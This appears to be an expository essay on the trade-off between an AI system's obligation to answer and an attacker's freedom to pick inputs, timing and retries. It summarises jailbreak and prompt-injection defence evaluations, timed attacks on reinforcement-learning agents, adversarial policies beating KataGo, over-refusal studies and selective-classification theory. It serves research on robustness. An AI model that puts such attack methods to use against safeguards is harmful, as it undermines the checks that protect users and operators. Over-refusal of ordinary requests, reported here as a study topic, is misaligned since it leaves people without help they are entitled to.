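# The defender's obligation to respond and the attacker's freedom to choose when to strike

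## Systems that must answer and attackers who choose when to ask

Many AI systems take input from anyone. A chatbot answers questions from strangers, a spam filter sorts whatever mail arrives, and an image classifier labels the photographs that people upload. Most senders are honest, but an attacker wants the system to make a particular mistake, such as labelling a forged document as genuine or explaining something its developer wants it to withhold. The system has to handle each input as it arrives, usually within seconds, while the attacker chooses what to send, when to send it and how often to try again.

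An *obligation to respond* is a rule, design or commercial need that makes a system give a substantive answer to every input. Declining to give one is called *abstention*. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, abstains when it writes "I don't know" or refuses a request as dangerous. Few systems must answer every input, but some dealers in financial markets come close. They post firm quotes, which are prices at which they must trade with anyone, and economists have measured how much this costs them.

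### Where the obligation comes from

Some output formats give a model no way to decline. An image classifier computes a probability for each of its classes (cat, dog, truck) and returns the most probable one. If no class means "decline", the classifier will label even a picture of random noise as one of these things. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) study attacks on such classifiers in which the attacker sees only the final label. They point out that forced answers also help the attacker, who can tell whether an attempt worked as long as the model responds. Forcing an answer has a similar but weaker effect on language models. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), a study of harmless requests that models refuse, older models declined more often when the prompt did not force an answer. With an unforced prompt, one Llama 2 model refused 74% of the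 time when asked to judge whether a text was offensive.

Test scoring also encourages models to answer, though it doesn't force them to. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models keep producing confident falsehoods partly because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while declining earns zero, so guessing scores better whenever *p* is above zero, even if it is only 1 in 365, as when guessing someone's birthday. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, which are standard tests developers use to compare models, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

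Their remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A penalty of 1 point makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 only above 75%, and a penalty of 9 only above 90%.

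The same team's follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), includes an experiment on how scoring by accuracy alone can make a useful safeguard look harmful. Four leading models of late 2025 answered 4,326 factual questions. The researchers then added a simple check, in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. The check reduced errors on all four models. It also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for xAI's Grok 4, because some of the withheld answers were right. A developer who chose by accuracy alone would have rejected the check, even though all four models scored better with it when each error lost a point.

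Those questions test ignorance and involve no attacker, but graders sometimes treat safety refusals the same way. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores when it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026, and one set counted every refusal as a failure.

Customers also want answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate their satisfaction with an AI system's responses on a five-point scale. Right answers scored about three quarters of a point higher than wrong ones, and right and wrong answers together averaged nearly two points higher than refusals. Even wrong answers alone scored higher than refusals, although participants rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. Participants' overall opinion of the system did not differ significantly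 between versions that never refused and versions that refused 2 or 4 times in 18, so they may dislike refusals less than the scores for single responses suggest.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied logs of real conversations with 15 models, most of them now old. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse one prompt and answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared what users did next when a model refused a prompt with some sign of risk and when it answered one. In 7 of the 13 cases with enough data, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other 6 showed no distinguishable effect.

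Developers act on this kind of evidence. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant*, its March 2026 announcement of a ChatGPT model, OpenAI reported that it had cut unnecessary refusals after users found the previous model overly cautious. In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, the company writes that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'" and that it needs Claude to be helpful to operate as a company. Anthropic also designs its systems to avoid refusals. When the safety filters on Claude Fable 5 flag a request, a weaker model answers it, and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's reason, that this is "a far better experience than an outright refusal". These companies' models still refuse some requests, so they have no strict obligation to answer, but each refusal has a downside for the developer.

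Finally, some tasks need an action at every step. A program that drives a car at motorway speed sets the steering and brakes many times a second, and leaving both unchanged is itself a choice that can kill someone. Stopping therefore helps only if the task has a harmless "null action", Anthropic's phrase in *Claude's Constitution* for pausing a model or having it stop what it is doing. Anthropic judges that this is rarely harmful. That seems right for most conversations, where the user just goes without an answer. It is less obvious for a software agent halfway through moving a hospital's records between databases.

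### What the attacker is free to choose

The attacker's freedom has three parts, and a defence against one can leave the others untouched.

An attacker who can choose the input can send things that honest users would almost never send. An attacker who can choose the moment can wait for a new model release, for an hour when no human reviewer is on duty or, in a market, for news that makes a dealer's posted price wrong. The defender has to be ready at all of those moments because the attacker needs only one. An attacker who can choose the number of attempts can keep trying until one succeeds, losing little with each failure. Repetition can work even for someone who learns nothing from failure. The logs that Kireyev used contain identical prompts that the same model refused on one occasion and answered on another. A cap on queries per user limits the number of attempts, but someone with a single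 query left can still choose what it contains and when to send it.

Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, puts all three freedoms into one mathematical model, which builds on work by Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty. A learning program sees one item per round and either predicts its label, 0 or 1, or abstains. The items come at random from a fixed distribution, but the adversary may substitute an item of its choosing in as many rounds as it likes. The program never finds out which items were substituted, even afterwards. However, the adversary must decide whether to substitute before it sees the random item, and it cannot falsify the true label that the program learns at the end of the round.

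Even this fairly restrained adversary breaks the usual guarantees of machine learning, which assume that future items are drawn independently from the same distribution as past ones. That assumption is no longer safe for any item the program sees.

### Average-case and worst-case error

A system's *average-case error* is the share of inputs from ordinary use that it gets wrong, while its *worst-case error* is how badly it does on the inputs an attacker would pick.

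Suppose a system makes a harmful error on 1 in 100,000 ordinary queries. Someone who sends it 100,000 queries drawn at random from ordinary use will get one such error on average. The chance of getting at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 63%. Sending many queries is therefore enough on its own to make a very rare error likely.

The rate of 1 in 100,000 is a correct average, but it depends on what users ask as much as on the system, so it does not apply to someone who searches for errors. If all the harmful errors occur on questions about one obscure piece of equipment, the average is low because ordinary users hardly ever ask about it. An attacker who has discovered the gap can ask about that equipment in every query.

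An attacker can still fail. The system must contain an error, and finding it takes attempts, skill and some signal about which attempts came close. How much effort this takes has to be measured, and the result depends on who does the testing. An *adaptive attacker* studies the defence and fits the attack to it. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that tests against attackers who do not adapt are unreliable and overestimate robustness.

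Economists call a related problem *adverse selection*, in which the people who choose to deal with you tend to be those who gain at your expense. A health insurer that must sell to everyone at one price faces this problem when mostly sick people sign up.

### Counting what a system declines

A system can avoid a forced mistake by declining to answer, but refusals need their own metrics. Suppose a chatbot receives ten queries, of which nine are honest and harmless and one asks for help with a crime. It answers eight of the honest queries, two of them wrongly. It declines the criminal request and the remaining honest query, which asks about the safe dose of a painkiller.

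*Coverage* is the share of inputs that a system answers, here eight out of ten, or 80%. *Selective risk* is the error rate among the inputs it answers, here two out of eight, or 25%. A *false refusal* is a refusal of an honest, harmless request. The chatbot received nine such requests and refused one, the painkiller question. If it had also declined the two questions it got wrong, its selective risk would have dropped to zero, but its coverage would have dropped to 60% and its false refusals would have risen to three in nine.

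Real systems differ widely on these measures. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, the company compares two of its own models on a test of factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 48% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | 76% |

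o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Both selective risks are averages over a fixed list of questions, so they are no better than any other average at predicting how a model will do on questions an attacker chooses.

A refusal can come from the language model or from a separate filter. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers sent 7,664 prompts to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A filter run by the provider stopped 794 of them, and the model refused another 790. Coverage and false refusal therefore describe the whole system, including its filters.

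Heinzler counts every wrong prediction as an error, but counts an abstention as an error only if the item was a genuine random one. The program can therefore abstain on any number of the adversary's items without penalty, but is still penalized if it abstains on everything. An operator would like to score its own system the same way, counting it as an error to turn away an honest user but not an attacker, but it usually cannot tell them apart.

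### Five views and three disputes

Five views compete over how much robustness is possible on these terms:

- A system that must answer cannot become robust, because it errs on some inputs and the attacker is free to look for them.
- A right to decline restores guarantees, even against an attacker who picks the inputs.
- Declining safely is nearly as hard as answering safely, since the system must still recognise what to decline.
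- The obligation is worth its losses, as it can be for dealers who post binding prices and charge all their customers a little to cover the damage.
- The rules of timing should change, so that striking a moment before the defender can react no longer pays.

Much of the disagreement comes down to three points:

- What further attempts gain the attacker, and whether the gain levels off.
- What declining costs honest users.
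- Whether the defender can link queries to one another and act between them.

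## The view that a system which must answer cannot be made robust

The most pessimistic of the five views comes from adversarial machine learning, the field that studies deliberate attacks on learned models. Its best-known researchers include Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich and Milad Nasr of OpenAI. Their case rests on a long record of defences that looked strong until someone seriously attacked them, and on an explanation of why this keeps happening. They have not proved that robustness is impossible.

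### The defender moves first

A developer trains, tests and releases a model before the attacker has to decide what to do. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues note that operators usually freeze a model after testing so that retraining does not introduce new faults. The attacker can therefore send thousands of queries to the same unchanged model.

Let *L*(*d*, *a*) be the share of the attacker's goals that attack *a* achieves against defence *d*. The defender picks *d* first and the attacker then picks the *a* that works best against it, so the defender can do no better than the minimum over *d* of the maximum over *a* of *L*(*d*, *a*). If the attacker had to commit first, its success would be the maximum over *a* of the minimum over *d*, which is never higher and often lower. Rock-paper-scissors is the extreme case, because a player who sees the other's hand before choosing wins every round.

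An obligation to answer adds to this advantage, because the answers guide the attacker's search. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues study a well-known attack of this kind on image classifiers, which looks for a barely visible change that produces a wrong label. They prove that even a classifier trained on such attacks cannot reliably fend off this attack if it always returns its most probable label. It must sometimes respond differently, and it must be able to treat the same image differently depending on earlier queries. They add that an attacker can learn to get round a fixed rule for when to do this.

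### Why a list of old attacks overstates robustness

The simplest way to test a defence is to run a list of known attacks against it and count how many succeed. In the notation above, this finds the maximum of *L*(*d*, *a*) over the attacks on the list, which cannot exceed the maximum over all possible attacks and may be far below it. The gap tends to be large because the developer has often seen the list, or one like it, and adjusted the defence until those attacks stopped working. A spam filter can block every message in last year's collection and still let through one that a spammer has since rewritten to evade it.

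Researchers learned this from image classifiers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, treats robustness as separate from ordinary performance, since small changes to an image could reduce even a classifier with superhuman accuracy to random guessing. Testing practice did improve. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences whose developers tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

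Tramèr and colleagues then picked 13 recent defences from three leading conferences and got past all of them. Almost all had come with an adaptive evaluation, but in many cases the developers had reused others' attacks on earlier defences without adapting them to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known tools. Most of the defences added no robustness. No single attack would have beaten all 13, and the team concluded that nobody can automate adaptive testing, because each defence needs its own analysis.

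Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that language models have made the problem even harder. Research on images mostly studied a deliberately restricted version, in which the attacker may change each pixel by only a small amount, such as 8 steps on a scale of 255. That version remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. Someone attacking a chatbot faces no comparable limit, because the developer wants it never to give certain answers, whatever the user types. Developers also lack a good automatic way to find the worst inputs. For image classifiers, an algorithm could find them more reliably than any person, so developers could generate strong attacks in bulk and train against them. The best attacks on language models often come from human experts.

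### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions attacked 12 published defences for language models. Tramèr and colleagues had earlier run the same kind of test on image classifiers. Some of the 12 defences aim to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce something its developer forbids. Others aim to stop prompt injections, in which a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email or a web page.

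The developers of most of the 12 defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team achieved more than 90% of its attack goals against most of the defences. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which use extra wording to keep a model on its user's task, had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's stock attacks. The adaptive attacks succeeded on more than 95% of goals against both. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained by its developers to ignore planted instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. For Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, it reached 100%. The attacks also got past separate filters, though one filter held the success rate to 71%.

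How robust a model appears can depend on the attack used to test it. The benchmark's stock attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence added. The team's automated search, which could send up to 800 queries for each goal and adjust to the responses, succeeded on 75% of goals against the same undefended model.

The team also ran an online competition with prize money and more than 500 participants. It compared people with the automated search on 29 scenarios, each of which paired a defence with a model. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The best individual among those who tried all 29 scenarios succeeded in 75%.

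Most single submissions failed. With Spotlighting, 0.4% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini on its low reasoning setting and 43.7% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without it, the figures were 0.5% and 28.8%. The success rate varied far more with the model than with the defence. Participants differed in skill and effort, so the higher rate for Gemini with Spotlighting does not show that the defence did harm, but these figures give no sign that it helped.

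Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how the defence works and has ample computing power. The first assumption follows a convention in computer security that a system should stay safe even if the enemy knows its design. They write that their aim is "not to study how hard it is to break any particular defense", only whether it is effective. They also use the cryptographers' standard of safety, under which a code may rely on the attacker's lack of computing power if breaking it would take more than current technology can supply. If a cluster of rented processors can break a defence in 24 hours, they argue, nobody should treat it as secure by that standard.

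Later work has produced better defences without reaching that standard. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes a way of training an attacking model and a defending model against each other. On one of the models tested, this training reduced the success rates of three established attack methods from 45%, 49% and 62% to 7%, 10% and 25%. However, the rates were generally higher than on a fixed set of prompts. The three methods are also general-purpose, a kind that Nasr and colleagues consider too weak unless tailored to the defence, so the true worst-case rate is probably higher.

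*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examines how well several safeguards work in combination and requires adaptive testing before reporting any number. The attacker in these tests knows the defence and targets the quantity each safeguard computes. The researchers could not build such an attack for one safeguard within their budget, and they flag that result separately.

Many of the systems in these experiments were free to refuse, and attackers still got past them. The results therefore do not show that the obligation to respond is what makes systems fragile. A system that cannot refuse has one defence fewer, so it would probably do no better.

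### Agents that must act at every step

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and reward which action to take in each situation. It has to act at every step, so an attacker who can interfere with its inputs can wait until a wrong action would do the most harm.

In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) measured what an attacker gains by choosing when to strike. Earlier researchers had altered the agent's view of the game at every step. But an attacker can strike or hold off at each step, which gives 2^*L* possible schedules in an episode of *L* steps. To avoid searching them all, Lin and colleagues used the agent's action probabilities to judge which moments mattered. They struck only when the gap between the probabilities of its most and least probable actions exceeded a threshold.

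The video game Pong shows why this works. While the ball is far from the agent's paddle, moving up is about as good as moving down, so a mistake does no harm. Just before the ball arrives, the agent strongly prefers one direction, and a mistake loses the point. Across five Atari games and two kinds of agent, striking at an average of 25% of steps reduced the agent's score as much as striking at every step. Fewer strikes also give the defender fewer chances to notice the attack. In a second set of experiments, the attackers steered agents into situations chosen up to 40 steps in advance, succeeding more than 70% of the time in three of the five games.

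Later research has mostly strengthened the finding. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to teams of cooperating agents, choosing the steps at which an attack would most reduce the team's expected future reward. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), the attacker removes some of the actions available to agents that learned by playing against copies of themselves. In a family of simplified poker games, the advantage of well-chosen removals over random ones grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. More training did not help the attacked agents recover.

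Some evidence counts against this view. Agents that carry a memory from one video frame to the next are harder to disrupt with a single altered frame. *CIVA* (2026), which presents an attack on such agents, reports that attacks planned one frame at a time do poorly at building up an effect over a long episode.

These attackers also have unusual powers. They can tamper with the agent's observations or its options, and Lin and colleagues also needed to read the agent's neural network. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attacker with full access to the agent who records its observations, actions and rewards, a setting it calls "easily satisfied in the real world". That is plausible for a game-playing agent that anyone can download, but much less so for a car whose sensor readings never leave the vehicle.

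### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Lin and colleagues found that the better-performing of their two kinds of agent was harder to attack in most games, and suggested that stronger agents might be more robust in general. The board game Go is a severe test of that idea, because the best programs play far better than any human and an opponent limited to legal moves has none of the special powers just described.

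Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained an adversary by playing it many times against a frozen copy of KataGo, with the adversary learning only from its own moves. They also let it query KataGo's neural network to predict replies. The adversary was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The adversary won by luring KataGo into blunders, although it played Go poorly and lost to amateurs.

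The experiment illustrates the argument about order of moves on a small scale. The team's first adversary beat KataGo, with its search switched off, in 99.9% of games by inducing it to pass too early, which let the adversary end the game while ahead on points. Passing is the closest thing in Go to declining to respond, and here it lost KataGo the games. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and trained a second adversary against the patched program. The second adversary won all 1,048 test games against the version without search, using a different trick in which KataGo fails to protect a large ring-shaped group of stones.

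KataGo's developer and other researchers have since tried to repair the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from known attacks to the program's training.
- Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they alternately trained a defender against the latest adversary and an adversary against the latest defender.
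- They also built a new program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the old type was at fault.

In each case they trained new adversaries against the repaired program. The "search" column gives the amount of look-ahead the program used before each move. A value of 512 is well above what KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level.

| Repair | Program's search per move | New adversary's win rate |
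|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Known attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. Most of the other successful adversaries used variations on the ring-shaped group. People can easily learn to defend against all of these variations, but programs trained on some of them still failed to recognise the rest.

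Go should have been an easy case for robustness, because its programs are far better than people on average, an opponent has only a limited set of legal moves, and playing well means playing well against someone who wants you to lose. Tseng and colleagues conclude that robustness will probably be harder to achieve in settings without these advantages. The inference is reasonable, although all the strong programs they tested learned mainly by playing against themselves, and the weakness may come from that method. They suggest other training methods that might avoid the weakness.

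### Breaking a defence and the price of doing so

The obvious reply is that a defence can be broken and still be hard to break. Safes are rated by how many minutes the door held against skilled people with tools, and a safe is still considered useful even if it eventually opened. Similarly, a defence that a well-funded research team can break may still stop nearly everyone who would try.

The Go repairs support this. None made attacks impossible, but all of them made attacks harder. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them. One adversary beat the final defender in 81% of games at a search of 512 but only 4% at 4,096, and further training did not improve it. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports a similar result for KataGo's December 2023 version, with a ring-attack adversary's win rate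 falling from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as much.

Pessimists can answer that using an attack can take much less effort than discovering it. Wang and colleagues used a great deal of computing power to find the ring trick, but human experts then learned it and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Later attackers can reuse what one attacker discovers, at least until the defender fixes the weakness.

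A second reply is that models are improving anyway. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack than older ones, but they attribute this to progress on average-case failures and say that worst-case security has "barely improved". Their own argument makes that hard to establish, because if nobody can measure worst-case robustness well, a real improvement could also go unnoticed. They also doubt that jailbreaks are easier to prevent than errors in image classification. A model only has to avoid certain outputs and need not get every answer right, but they point out that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms.

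The record also has an exception. Nasr and colleagues left out a family of defences called "plan-then-execute", in which an agent settles its whole sequence of actions before it reads anything an outsider could have written. They skipped these because their attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, since text that arrives after the plan is final cannot change it. So a system can respond to every request and still be robust against one kind of attack, provided that the attacker's input cannot affect what the system does. However, such designs suit only a limited range of tasks. For example, an assistant that has to read an email to find out what its user needs done cannot settle its plan before opening the email.

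## The view that a right to decline restores guarantees

The pessimists rely mainly on experiments. A more hopeful view comes from learning theory, the branch of computer science that proves how much data a program needs to learn a rule. Since 2020, researchers have proved that a program allowed to decline inputs can limit an attacker to few successes, whatever inputs the attacker picks, while turning away few honest users. Their proofs need assumptions that fit language models poorly, though they suit some other systems well.

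### When declining is better than guessing

C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition, published the basic rule for when to decline in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer carries none and declining carries a penalty of *c*. An answer with probability *e* of being wrong has an average penalty of *e*, so the program should decline whenever *e* is greater than *c*.

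Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and declining as a loss of 0.2, and the program has to read three smudged digits with error probabilities of 5%, 15% and 40%. Answering all three gives an average loss of 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.60, and declining all three also gives a loss of 0.60. Under Chow's rule, the program answers the first two and declines the third, which lowers the average loss to 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.40. The penalties that Kalai and colleagues want tests to impose lead to the same rule, and their confidence threshold *t* corresponds to a loss of 1 − *t* for declining.

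Chow's rule requires a penalty for declining to answer, and sometimes nobody can specify one. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a car's autopilot that hands control back to the driver. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2023) describes two alternatives. A developer can set a maximum error rate and have the classifier answer as many inputs as possible within it, or set a minimum share of inputs to answer and have the classifier make as few errors as possible.

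El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, called this kind of problem selective classification and studied how much accuracy a classifier gains by answering less. Let *f*(*x*) be the classifier's label for input *x* and *y* the true label. Let *g*(*x*) be 1 if the classifier answers and 0 if it declines, and let ℓ be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Then:

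- coverage = E[*g*(*x*)]
- selective risk = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) × *g*(*x*)] / E[*g*(*x*)]

E stands for the average over the inputs that the classifier will meet.

### A guarantee that holds only for ordinary inputs

Geifman and El-Yaniv showed how to give an image classifier a guaranteed error rate. Their method uses an already trained network's highest class probability as a confidence score, and the classifier declines any image that scores below a threshold. To set the threshold, the method tries different values on a sample of labelled images and looks for the one that lets the classifier answer the most images while keeping the error rate, plus an allowance for chance variation in the sample, below a target.

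On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% with probability 99.9%, while the classifier classified almost 60% of the images. A classification counted as correct if the true class was among the network's top five predictions. When only the top prediction counted, the classifier met the same target by classifying about 26% of the images.

The 99.9% confidence level accounts for bad luck in drawing the sample, but the guarantee covers only the average case and no longer holds once an attacker picks the images. In the ImageNet test, the classifier gave a wrong answer to about 1 image in 90, and an attacker needs to find only one such image, which can then be sent repeatedly.

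Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, tried this on SelectiveNet, a later method by Geifman and El-Yaniv. They trained it on eight handwritten lower-case letters and then tested it on a set in which half of the images were near-identical copies of a few misread letters. The error rate was 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.78% in the adversarial test, but the share of images declined rose only from 21% to 24%. On a test set that was half capital letters, which it had never seen, SelectiveNet declined 46% of the images and had an error rate of 0.81%. Declining on low confidence can therefore work well against unfamiliar inputs and still fail against inputs that someone has chosen because the classifier gets them wrong.

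### Declining near the decision boundary

A classifier divides its possible inputs into regions, one for each label, and the decision boundary is where the regions meet. Many attacks on image classifiers make a small change that pushes an image just across this boundary. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, study a classifier that declines every input within a distance *γ* of the decision boundary. To fool this classifier, an attacker has to push an input across the boundary and then a further *γ* past it.

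Laidlaw and Feizi define natural error as the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong or declines. Adversarial error is the share of ordinary inputs that an attacker can get the classifier to answer wrongly by moving each input by at most *ε*. Let *F*(*m*) be the share of ordinary inputs that are on the wrong side of the boundary, or on the right side but less than *m* from it. They prove that natural error equals *F*(*γ*) and that adversarial error is at most *F*(*ε* − *γ*).

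Suppose the attacker can move an input by 8 units, and that *F* is 5% at 0, 12% at 3, 20% at 5 and 40% at 8. The choice of *γ* then has these effects:

| Distance *γ* within which the classifier declines | Natural error | Adversarial error (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 40% |
| 3 | 12% | 20% |
| 8 | 40% | 5% |

In this invented example, a small margin reduces adversarial error by more than it increases natural error. Laidlaw and Feizi found the same for a real image classifier. They got better results by training one network to learn both the labels and the region in which to decline, which reduced both kinds of error on two standard image datasets.

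The approach has two weaknesses. Computing the exact distance to the boundary is infeasible for a large neural network, so the basic version runs its own attack on each incoming image and declines if the attack changes the label. If that attack is weak, the system classifies images it should decline. The guarantee also covers only changes smaller than *ε*, whereas someone attacking a chatbot can type anything. Tramèr later showed that, even for small changes, detecting altered inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly.

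### Declining after seeing the whole batch

Goldwasser and colleagues removed the limit on distance. Their attacker may submit any input at all and knows the training data, the true labels and the algorithm. In return, the program sees all the test inputs before it answers any of them. The setting has four steps:

1. The program receives *n* training inputs from an ordinary distribution, each with its correct label (0 or 1), and picks a classifier *h* that fits them all.
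2. Nature draws *n* honest test inputs from the same distribution.
3. The attacker replaces as many of the test inputs as it likes with inputs of its own.
4. The program looks at the resulting batch, without labels, and decides which inputs to decline. It labels the rest with *h*.

The main assumption is that the true rule belongs to a known class of classifiers. Learning theorists measure the richness of a class by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible pattern of labels. For example, rules that label a number 1 if it lies inside some interval and 0 otherwise can give two numbers any pattern of labels. This class has a VC dimension of 2 because no interval contains the smallest and largest of three numbers without the middle one.

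Their algorithm, Rejectron, searches the class for a classifier that agrees with *h* on every training input but disagrees with it on as many test inputs as possible. The training data cannot determine which of the two is right where they disagree. If they disagree on more than a share *ε* of the batch, Rejectron declines every input on which they differ and repeats the search on the remaining inputs. It stops when no such classifier disagrees with *h* on more than that share.

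This limits errors because the classifiers in the search include the true rule, which disagrees with *h* wherever *h* is wrong. If *h* were wrong on inputs that Rejectron had not yet declined, and those inputs made up more than a share *ε* of the batch, the search would continue. When the search stops, the attacker can have caused errors on at most a share *ε* of the batch.

Rejectron declines few honest inputs because it never declines a training input. Honest test inputs come from the same distribution, so a rule that accepts all the training inputs will probably accept nearly all of them too. A rule built from very many comparisons could accept the training inputs by chance, but the number of comparisons is limited because each round of the search removes more than a share *ε* of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/*ε* rounds.

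For a class of VC dimension *d*, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the errors and the declined honest inputs each come to at most this share of *n*:

*ε* = √((2*d*/*n*) × log₂(2*n*)) + (1/*n*) × log₂(1/*δ*)

With *d* = 2, *n* = 10,000 and *δ* = 1%, the share is about 7.6%. With a million training and a million test inputs, it falls to about 0.9%. Halving the share takes roughly four times as much data, compared with twice as much when there is no attacker. They also prove that for some classes no algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors.

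The bound on declined inputs applies to the original batch of honest inputs, before the attacker replaces any. If the attacker replaces 95% of the batch, the program can decline all of the remaining 5% and stay within a limit of 7.6%. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that the program may disproportionately decline inputs from groups of people underrepresented in the training data.

Suppose the program is learning an interval, and its training inputs include 2 and 9, with label 0, and 4 and 6, with label 1. The true interval must then contain everything from 4 to 6 but neither 2 nor 9. Only numbers between 2 and 4 or between 6 and 9 are in doubt, and a program that declines those makes no errors. More training data narrows the two gaps until few honest inputs fall into them. This case is easy enough that the program could answer each input as it arrived, without the batch.

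Now suppose that every training input has label 0. The true interval could lie in the gap between any two neighbouring training inputs, so almost every new number is in doubt. A program that declined whenever it was in doubt would decline nearly every input, but one that always answered 0 would let an attacker who knows the interval place all its inputs inside it. A program that sees the whole batch can count the test inputs in each gap. It declines those in any gap that holds more than, say, 5 and answers 0 to the rest. The true interval fits inside a single gap, so the program makes at most 5 errors. Honest inputs seldom crowd into a gap that contains no training input, so the program declines few of them.

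A program that had to answer each input on arrival could not do this, because the first of 400 inputs in a gap looks the same as a single stray one. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest uses where waiting is acceptable, such as running a detector for offensive images once a day and having people inspect the images it declines. A chatbot has to answer each question before the rest of the day's traffic arrives.

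They extend the result in several directions:

- If the test inputs come from one fixed distribution, however strange, a program that has studied a batch of them can go on to answer future inputs from that distribution one at a time. This helps against an attacker who keeps doing the same thing, but not against one who changes tactics after the batch.
- A second algorithm decides what to decline without using any labels. It has almost the same bounds and works with more than two classes, but it may decline more inputs unnecessarily.
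- Rejectron still works if each training label has some chance, below one half, of being wrong, provided that it gets extra data.
- If even the best classifier in the class has an error rate of *η*, no algorithm can guarantee that both the error rate and the share of honest inputs declined are below √(*η*/8). With *η* at 2%, that floor is 5%.

### Declining one input at a time

In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) did without the batch by giving the program the correct label at the end of every round. They introduced the setting that Heinzler later adopted, in which inputs arrive one at a time and the program can decline the adversary's inputs without penalty.

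The simplest example is a rule that gives a number the label 1 if it is at or above an unknown cut-off between 0 and 1. The labels seen so far leave a gap in which the cut-off might lie. If the program must answer, the adversary can keep choosing numbers inside the gap, ever closer to the cut-off, and cause mistakes in a fixed share of all rounds. A program that declines inside the gap makes no mistakes.

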